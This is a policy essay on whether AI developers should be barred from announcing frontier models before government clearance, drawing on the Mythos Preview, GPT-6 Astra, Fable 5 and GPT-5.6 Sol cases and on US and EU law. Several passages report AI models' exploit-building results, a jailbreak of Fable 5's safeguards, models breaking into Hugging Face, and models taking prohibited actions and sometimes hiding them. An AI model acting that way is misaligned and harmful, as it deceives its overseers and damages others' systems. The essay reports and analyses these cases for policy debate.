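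The announcement in this example may do harm even though it is true. The 40 people who bought the old product are left with a network that no longer grows, and the customers who wait for the new one do not take that loss into account. Farrell and Saloner show that the total loss can exceed the gain. The gain can also exceed the loss, since without the announcement everyone might stay with a worse product.

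Chatbots fit this model only loosely. Someone who can change AI models in a few minutes has no reason to wait for the next one. The model fits better where switching is hard, for example when a company is about to sign a long contract or when programmers build their tools around one family of open-weight models. The promise of an OpenAI open-weight model may have persuaded some of these programmers to wait.

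Early announcements may also discourage competitors from entering a market. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) concluded in *Truth or Consequences* that, to deter competitors, some software firms announced products long before they were ready. This motive seems less likely among the leading AI developers, who have tended to speed up in response to each other's successes.

Money is a more plausible motive, since developers must persuade investors to pay for the next model. OpenAI announced its open-weight plan on the same day as a $40 billion funding round, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both may be coincidences, because a company that is nearly always raising money will announce most of its products while doing so.

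### The vaporware dispute

Software companies announced so many products late or never delivered that the industry coined the word "vaporware" for them. In 1995, Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve a settlement between Microsoft and the U.S. Justice Department, which had accused the company of using unfair licensing terms to protect its operating system. He objected partly because the settlement did nothing about vaporware. He defined this as announcing a product before it is ready solely to stop customers from buying a competitor's product that is already on sale or about to be.

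Sporkin had seen internal Microsoft documents that pointed to the practice. In one, an employee described a plan to reduce the head start of Borland, a rival maker of programming tools, by announcing a Microsoft product early. But the Justice Department had not included vaporware in its complaint. In June 1995 an appeals court overturned Sporkin's decision, holding that a judge could not reject a settlement for failing to address conduct the government had not charged. The courts therefore never decided whether Microsoft's announcements had broken the law.

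Sporkin's definition would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on the company having a single purpose. OpenAI's o3 announcement advertised a product, impressed investors and recruited safety testers at the same time. The definition also leaves out the harm done when a company announces a product in good faith, with no thought of its rivals, and then rushes the tests to deliver it on time.

### Public dates and private deadlines

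OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's tests to meet a deadline that the public did not know about, but it postponed the voice mode beyond the time it had publicly promised and delayed the open-weight model within a loose public timetable. These cases are weak evidence against the idea that a public promise makes testing a formality, because outsiders can see a public date slip but usually learn of a rushed test only if someone leaks it. For example, the smaller o3 model came out on the last day of the month that Altman had named, and outsiders would not know whether its testers had enough time or hurried.

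OpenAI's public promises were also mostly vague, such as "in the coming weeks" or "later this summer", and it had promised GPT-6 Astra only "soon". The economics of early announcements partly explains this. A vague promise can persuade customers to wait, and the company loses little if it needs another month. A precise date is more persuasive, but missing it makes the next promise less believable. A ban on naming dates would therefore be a small burden on developers and would mostly forbid something OpenAI already tends to avoid.

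A ban on announcing launch dates before testing is finished could help when a company is tempted to name a specific date. An internal date is easier to move when no customer is expecting the product, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier to shelve for that reason. But the ban would not remove the internal deadline or other pressures to launch, such as a rival's conference, a funding round or an executive who wants the product out in May. A required minimum period for testing the final version of a model would have given GPT-4o's testers more than a week, whether or not OpenAI had told anyone the launch date.

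## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: announced while withheld

In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra while keeping both models from most users. Both companies made their announcements partly to warn people about what the models could do. A rule that made them wait for clearance before announcing would have delayed those warnings, so these cases are the strongest evidence against such a rule.

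OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in convincing English. Because it feared the model would be used for fake news and spam, the company described it publicly but at first released only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months, ending with the largest in November. By then the delay had lost much of its purpose, because two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the withheld model in August. One criticism was that OpenAI's publicity had undermined the delay, since few people would have bothered to copy a model they had never heard of. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the model posed little risk.

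The GPT-2 announcement also gave people little to act on. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, points out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, without knowing its effects, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a specific danger. The danger was attacks on flawed software, which people can fix if they have warning.

### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a programme to use it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability after testing stronger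 safeguards on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic's security researchers published their tests the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). One test started from flaws that the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash in each from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully up-to-date targets.

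Defenders and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Carlini and colleagues expect models that can find flaws to help defenders more in the long run, because programmers can check their code before anyone uses it. In the short run, they think attackers could gain more if developers are careless about release. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Fixing each one required a person to check the report, a maintainer to write a fix and users to install it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws before they were patched.

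The partners could have done this work in secret, so the public announcement was mainly useful to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues advised organisations without access to start looking for flaws with the models already on sale. They also advised them to install security updates much faster, because Mythos Preview could take a published fix, work out what flaw it repaired and build an attack on unrepaired machines in less than a day. Once a hospital or a small company hears this advice, it can act on it without using the model.

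Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unpatched flaws, so that people could check some of its claims later without attackers benefiting in the meantime. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had that exact report in April. The hash does not show how serious the flaw was or how many false alarms the model raised.

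### The leak in March

The public had learned of the model twelve days earlier. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft of the announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store and confirmed that it was testing the most capable model it had built.

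By then Anthropic's staff had been using the model for a month, and what the company called "early access customers" were also trying it, so Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on a small scale before announcing it.

A rule of full silence would have made the leak worse. Fortune could still have published the draft, but Anthropic could not have confirmed or corrected the story. Attackers would have learned of the model's abilities, while software makers would have had to guess whether the draft was genuine. The leak is also a reason to doubt that a company can keep a model secret for as long as a regulator might need.

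### Warning or advertisement

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. Three days later the Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders for the same reason, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. An executive order on AI followed.

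Security experts were more divided. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked, because reporters repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. But he also thought the people panicking were right about the underlying problem, even if nobody could say exactly when it would arrive.

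A few days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) and David Lie described the announcement as the kind of responsible disclosure researchers had long wanted, but complained that it left out the evidence needed to judge it. Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws, but not how often the model flagged code that was fine. If most of its findings are false, an attacker still needs experts to sort through them.

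Carlini and colleagues partly answer Schneier and Lie's question. Most of the flaws they describe are errors in how a program handles memory, and a standard tool can automatically confirm whether such an error is real. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had confirmed all 112 flaws found by the older Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent it. The question remains open for flaws that no tool can check. The 198 reports do not settle it, because Anthropic had filtered them before the contractors saw them.

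Other critics thought Mythos was a modest improvement. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model had attacked software whose sandboxing was turned off. Sandboxing confines a program so that a successful attack cannot spread to the rest of the computer. Newport noted in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which seemed to him like solid progress but nothing frightening. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use.

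Much of this disagreement comes from treating finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack as the same skill. Aisle showed that older models could find the flaws, but Schneier pointed out that turning a flaw into an attack is harder. The gap between 2 and 181 working attacks on Firefox is a difference in the ability to build attacks. Marcus's objection applies to some of the tests, but Carlini and colleagues also report an attack that broke out of both of a browser's sandboxes. The most independent evidence partly supports both sides. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than any earlier model available for comparison, but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

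*Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published its claims to build excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. The essay replies to Robert Wiblin, who had argued that withholding Mythos was costly for Anthropic because the model could have brought in enormous revenue. Both may be right, since a company that cannot yet sell a model safely loses sales by waiting but can recover some of the loss by telling investors how powerful the model is.

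When Anthropic began selling a similar model about two months later, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused it of repeating the "scare, hype, release" routine from the days of GPT-2. He noted that some of the people responsible for GPT-2, including Amodei, now run Anthropic. He doesn't mention that ordinary customers got only Claude Fable 5, the more heavily guarded of the two versions that Anthropic (2026) describes. Anthropic had given roughly this plan in April. Still, two months is a short time, and nobody outside the company decided that the safeguards were ready.

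A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement, which makes this kind of publicity hard to regulate. A ban on offers and safety claims would not cover it, because the company promotes its model by calling it dangerous. Rivals may also copy the method. Within a week of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public either, and Schneier guessed that it wanted some of the attention. If the problem is that the public sees only the successes a company selects, withholding the announcement is the wrong solution. Schneier and Lie want independent audits and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures, including failures.

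### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI's first announcement came sooner and contained less. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It published this the next day, giving the news first to Axios, whose *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) emphasised the delay. OpenAI explained what Critical meant and what it was doing about the risk, but gave no test scores and described no attack.

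OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions on its own), including during training. It promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

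Another post on 18 August connected the possible Critical rating with the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. Its perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence by itself, since the model might have seen the flaws used in that test during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. These were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was still reporting to V8's maintainers when it published the result.

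OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September but held back the advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get those first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Everyone else got a more cautious model, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

OpenAI's August statement was a weaker warning than Anthropic's. It told defenders that something might be coming but gave them no list of flaws and no access to the model. It also came only 27 days before release, whereas Anthropic's disclosure policy for software flaws allows up to 135 days before the details are published. A security team could use 27 days to install overdue updates or arrange extra staff, but nobody has shown how many did.

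The statement also did less to help attackers or advertise the model. It did not describe how an attack might work, and it committed OpenAI to safeguards that outsiders could later ask about. The 1 September post was closer to ordinary publicity.

### When each restriction would have applied

The table shows when each kind of restriction would first have blocked something the two companies said. The dates are based on the assumptions that an outside body has to clear a model for general release, and that it cleared Astra on 3 September but never cleared Mythos Preview.

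| Restriction before clearance | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full silence | 26 March, when Anthropic confirmed the leak | 7 August, the first warning |
| Ban on offers and safety claims | 7 April: the prices, the invitation to open-source maintainers to apply, and the claim that the model was Anthropic's best-aligned | 1 September: the claim that the safeguards sufficed, and perhaps the plans for access |
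| Ban on naming a date | Never | 1 September, and only for the word "soon" |
| Required notice | Never, but with a notice from 26 March | Never, but with a notice from 7 August |

Of the four restrictions, only full silence would have stopped the warnings. Under the three milder ones, Anthropic could still have described the flaws, and OpenAI could still have published its August statement almost unchanged. The two cases are therefore a strong argument against full silence but a weak one against the milder restrictions.

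Full silence would also keep the public waiting longest to hear about the models it most needs to know about, because dangerous models will usually take longest to meet the safety conditions. Mythos Preview never reached general release, so under this rule Anthropic might never have been allowed to mention it.

Lawmakers could soften the rule by letting a company announce a model once a reviewing body had cleared it for a limited preview. That might have let Anthropic speak on 7 April, but OpenAI would still have had to stay silent in August, when no customer had Astra yet. Lawmakers could instead exempt warnings, but someone would have to decide whether the Mythos announcement was one, and a company that wanted publicity would have a good reason to describe its next model as frightening.

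Letting developers clear their own models would avoid the silence, but the rule would then barely constrain them. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. If that policy had been the test for clearance, the company could have announced and sold the model whenever it liked.

### Models that only their makers know about

If the leak had not happened, Mythos Preview would have been in use inside Anthropic for six weeks before the public heard of it. The company's first Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers from its models, came out in February and discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. In April Anthropic disclosed that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly prohibited actions, and that in even rarer cases they seemed to have hidden this deliberately. It had also found mistakes in its own testing that could have led it to underestimate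 its models' capabilities. Outsiders would want to know these things while a model is in use, but they had to wait for the company to tell them.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways such secrecy could end badly. A company might use a system with harmful goals to help build its successors, and lose control of them before anyone outside noticed. Or the system might work as intended and give the company so much power that governments and competitors could no longer check it. Neither happened with Mythos Preview, but a rule against announcing systems before clearance would make both harder to notice.

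Some people have therefore proposed the opposite of an announcement ban. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* that companies should have to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. The two disagree about much else in AI policy. OpenAI came close to following their proposal on 7 August, when it spoke publicly the day after reaching its conclusion, whereas Anthropic took weeks.

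A duty like this is incompatible with full silence, because the same test result would both require a company to speak and forbid it from doing so. The duty could coexist with the milder restrictions, under which a company could report that a model can attack well-defended systems but could not invite customers, praise its safeguards or name a launch date.

The proposal would reveal to rivals how far a company had got, which may lead them to hurry if the race is close. Companies might also stop looking for capabilities that they would have to report. Leaving the company's name out of the public notice would reduce the first problem, though people would soon guess it because there are only a few leading developers. The second problem is harder to solve unless someone outside the company runs some of the tests.

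### Telling regulators in private

Supporters of a stricter rule can reply that if the aim is to warn people who can do something about the danger, a company can brief the government privately and announce the model publicly later. Officials would then learn of the model without attackers hearing of it, and the company would get no free advertising.

The Mythos case gives this reply some support. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials before 7 April, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell infers that those discussions led to the meeting with the banks that day. The leak had been public for nearly two weeks and could also have prompted the meeting, but it would be surprising if the discussions had played no part. The software makers in Project Glasswing also received the model and began fixing flaws before the public announcement. Most of the repair work depended on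 private reports and hardly at all on publicity.

Private reporting already exists in a limited form. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular, non-public summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Private briefings tend to reach large institutions. Bessent and Powell met with banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Schneier and Lie worry about regional banks, medical devices and industrial machinery. Mythos Preview was less likely to have examined the software in these fields, and its makers were less likely to be among Anthropic's partners. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could use a similar model to find flaws that Anthropic's staff had missed. Not even a government could brief every hospital and small software company in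 secret, because the information would soon leak.

A law that required Anthropic to brief only Washington would also have left a gap for foreign governments, though the same flaws were in computers everywhere. It would not have guaranteed any of the Canadian and British responses. The two countries' central banks arranged their meetings after the announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, The Decoder reports, published advice for defenders with the country's National Cyber Security Centre.

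A company also cannot report incidents it has not discovered. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. A single briefing also goes out of date, because developers keep changing the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper identify this gap in existing rules, which tend to assess a system at one moment. Private briefings also don't get the free checking that people like Schneier and the researchers at Aisle give public claims.

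Secrecy would also make the government harder to check. After the bank meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", but Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. The two accounts may be compatible, but people could compare them only because both were public. The government was also in court with Anthropic at the time, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to tell officials everything, and officials might be tempted to use what they learned.

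In a better version of the reply, the company would brief the government, and the government would warn the public. Officials could tell organisations to expect more attacks and install updates quickly, without naming the model or its maker. This would keep the useful warning and remove most of the advertising. It would work best for advice that does not depend on knowing which model is involved. But many experts doubted Anthropic's warning even with a named model and published tests, and an official warning with neither would be easier to ignore. The government would also have to be willing to issue the warning, so a law that required developers to stay silent would need a deadline after which they could speak for themselves.

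## Government review of AI models before release

American AI developers may give the federal government access to a frontier model before release, but no federal law requires it. Several bills in Congress would. Developers can announce a model whenever they like under the current voluntary arrangement and under the laws of California, New York and the European Union, though some provisions of those laws affect what they may say. A ban on announcing a model before it is cleared would require someone to clear it, and most of these rules don't assign anyone to do so.

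### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump set up the current arrangement in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach that level. The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

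The 30 days come before even the limited preview for trusted partners. If the order had existed in the spring and Anthropic had followed it, officials could have had access to Claude Mythos Preview in early March, a month before Anthropic's partners did.

The White House first planned a window of 90 days. It postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the window to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also bars using the relevant section to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

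Developers may still feel some pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect no penalties for staying out, but warn that a company that does so might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days when planning a release.

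The order makes the government's access subject to several conditions, including "nondisclosure requirements", protection of intellectual property and precautions against insiders. In that context, the most natural reading is that the nondisclosure requirements mean officials must keep the developer's secrets, and don't limit what the developer can say about its own model.

The classified tests are more likely to limit what a developer can say. Someone with a security clearance cannot publish classified results, so a company might be unable to reveal how its model scored or even whether the NSA had designated it as covered. It could still publish its own benchmark results, so the public could see the developer's assessment of a dangerous model but not the government's.

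### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They invited companies to a briefing, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the work was complete but would not describe the contents.

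CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September and that neither the government nor the companies had to say whether they had taken part. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

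Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of cyberattack tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That does not justify hiding whether a test took place. If a company launches a model without mentioning government testing, customers cannot tell whether officials tested it, found a problem with it or never saw it. A required one-sentence notice could fix this by stating whether the government had tested the model and whether the testing was finished.

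Government review has also affected who else can test a model. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that relays Politico. A senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1. If the purpose is safety, it is strange that Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in a public blog post while one of the world's best-funded government testing bodies had no access to the model.

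### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. In the weeks before launch, the American government, the British institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Three days after the launch, the government forced both models off the market.

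Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

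The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

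On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the suspension lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

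Most of these details come from Anthropic, which wanted its model back and had good reason to play down the danger. In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as a way to find a few minor, known flaws. Only the 30 June account mentions the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic may have learned more in between, since it said the directive gave no specific reasons and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

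According to Anthropic, the directive restricted access to the models but not what the company could say about them. Within hours, Anthropic published the time the directive arrived, guessed at the evidence behind it and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. CyberScoop quotes a similar complaint from Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, about the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

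The suspension shows that clearance may not last. Officials had tested Fable 5 before launch, but the government changed its mind within days because of a new report. If a law had required companies to return to complete silence about any model that lost its clearance, Anthropic could not have told its customers why the product had disappeared. Lawmakers could avoid this by permanently ending the silence requirement once a model is released.

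### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's customer list

The government tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while the company was advertising it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the model on 26 June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials.

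The government may have had a larger role than OpenAI's wording suggests. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved each customer's access during the preview. It called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. The framework did not exist yet, and this process differed from the order's plan, under which officials would test a model before trusted partners got it.

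The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had received a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that it would make the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

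A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the June order. But when OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the government was still using export controls to keep Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared similar treatment if it refused.

This disagreement would matter a great deal if a company had to stay silent until clearance. OpenAI would say it could speak from 7 July, while the White House would say it had never given clearance. A law would need a formal, dated decision rather than a message passed on in a meeting.

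OpenAI did not have to delay its announcement, and its post of 26 June included nearly everything an announcement normally would. The company published benchmark results in programming, biology and cybersecurity, along with prices ranging from $1 per million input tokens for Luna to $5 for Sol. It described the safeguards as its most robust yet, and promised general availability "in the coming weeks" and a very fast version of Sol in July.

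Any of the four levels of restriction would have changed this post. A ban on offers and safety claims would have removed the prices and the praise for the safeguards, and a ban on naming dates would have removed the timetable. Neither ban would have deprived the public of much useful information. OpenAI could still have reported the finding most useful to defenders, that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete attack on its own. This case therefore supports the milder restrictions more strongly than the Mythos Preview or Astra cases did.

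OpenAI revealed in the same post that the government had asked for the limited preview, and said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Without the post, the public might not have known that officials had a say in which companies could use a new product.

The post may also have put pressure on the reviewers. Once OpenAI had told customers that the models were coming within weeks, officials who wanted more time would have had to disappoint those customers as well as OpenAI. There is no direct evidence that the post hurried CAISI, and OpenAI could have pressed officials just as hard in private. Still, the possibility of such pressure is a reason to ban companies from announcing launch dates during a government review, even if they may announce them at other times.

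### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes how it would work:

1. Before a model's first release, or a release after substantial changes, the developer gives the NSA access to it, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
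2. The NSA has 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may extend this by another 30 days.
3. The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. An older U.S. Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties for developers, which include handing over detailed information about the system's design and training. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day. Developers could meet these duties by cooperating, so the bill would not require a system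 to pass a test before deployment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on outside auditors. It would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Large developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, whose definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual injury or damage, according to a comparison with state laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This wider definition would cover more near misses.

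Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish reports on new ones and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

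To stop a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

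This draft would have made the Fable 5 suspension much harder. The government would have had to show a judge how a technique for finding minor flaws could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic had obvious reasons to want that protection after June. A hearing would also have brought out the evidence that Anthropic said it never received in writing. But if the danger had been real, a judge might have been slow to act.

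These differences determine whether an announcement ban could work. The table shows what each measure requires before release and whether it would produce a decision that could allow the developer to announce its system.

| Measure | Condition for release | Would it produce clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | None, because government access is voluntary | No |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review and, in general, action on its recommendations | Yes, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
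| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compliance with the developer's duties | Not necessarily, since complying is not the same as passing |
| Anthropic's draft | No government approval, but a judge can halt a model | No |

A ban on announcing a model until the government clears it would work only with the American AI Security Act or with the MONITOR Act and its approval requirement. Under Anthropic's draft, a model is lawful unless a judge stops it, so there would be no clearance to end the ban. Before imposing such a ban, Congress would have to create a review that ends in a decision.

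The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, covers access, review and deployment, not publicity. Baker Botts' account of Anthropic's draft doesn't mention any limit on announcements either. Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish more about their models.

### State and European law

California's SB 53 also relies on publication instead of approval. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the day of its release. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part that outside evaluators played. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security. The law does not prevent them from announcing a model months before release.

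SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. AI laws generally don't regulate announcements, and this rule is the clearest exception, though it covers whether a statement is true and not when a company makes it.

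The provision also covers publicity that frightens people, which a ban on offers and safety claims would not cover. It applies to statements about risk that make a model sound either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a company that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger could break the law. An honest but excited warning would probably fall under the good-faith exception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with SB 53 and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes a growing consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers are trying to get companies to disclose more about their models, which is almost the opposite of banning announcements.

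The European Union's AI Act is stricter in some ways. Levi and colleagues point out that it places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models and sets large penalties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, a high threshold of training computation. This can happen well before release, so the Commission may know about a model before the public does. The Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information they receive, but it does not require the developer to keep the model secret.

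Many of the Act's duties apply when a company places a system or model "on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether for money or free. Announcing a model doesn't count as supplying it, but giving a single European customer a limited preview probably would.

Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a product offered for sale online counts as "made available" even before delivery if the offer targets users in the EU. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, so a developer that took paid orders from Europeans for a finished chatbot could be placing it on the market before anyone had used it. It is less clear how this applies to a general-purpose model without a product around it, because the Act treats models separately from systems.

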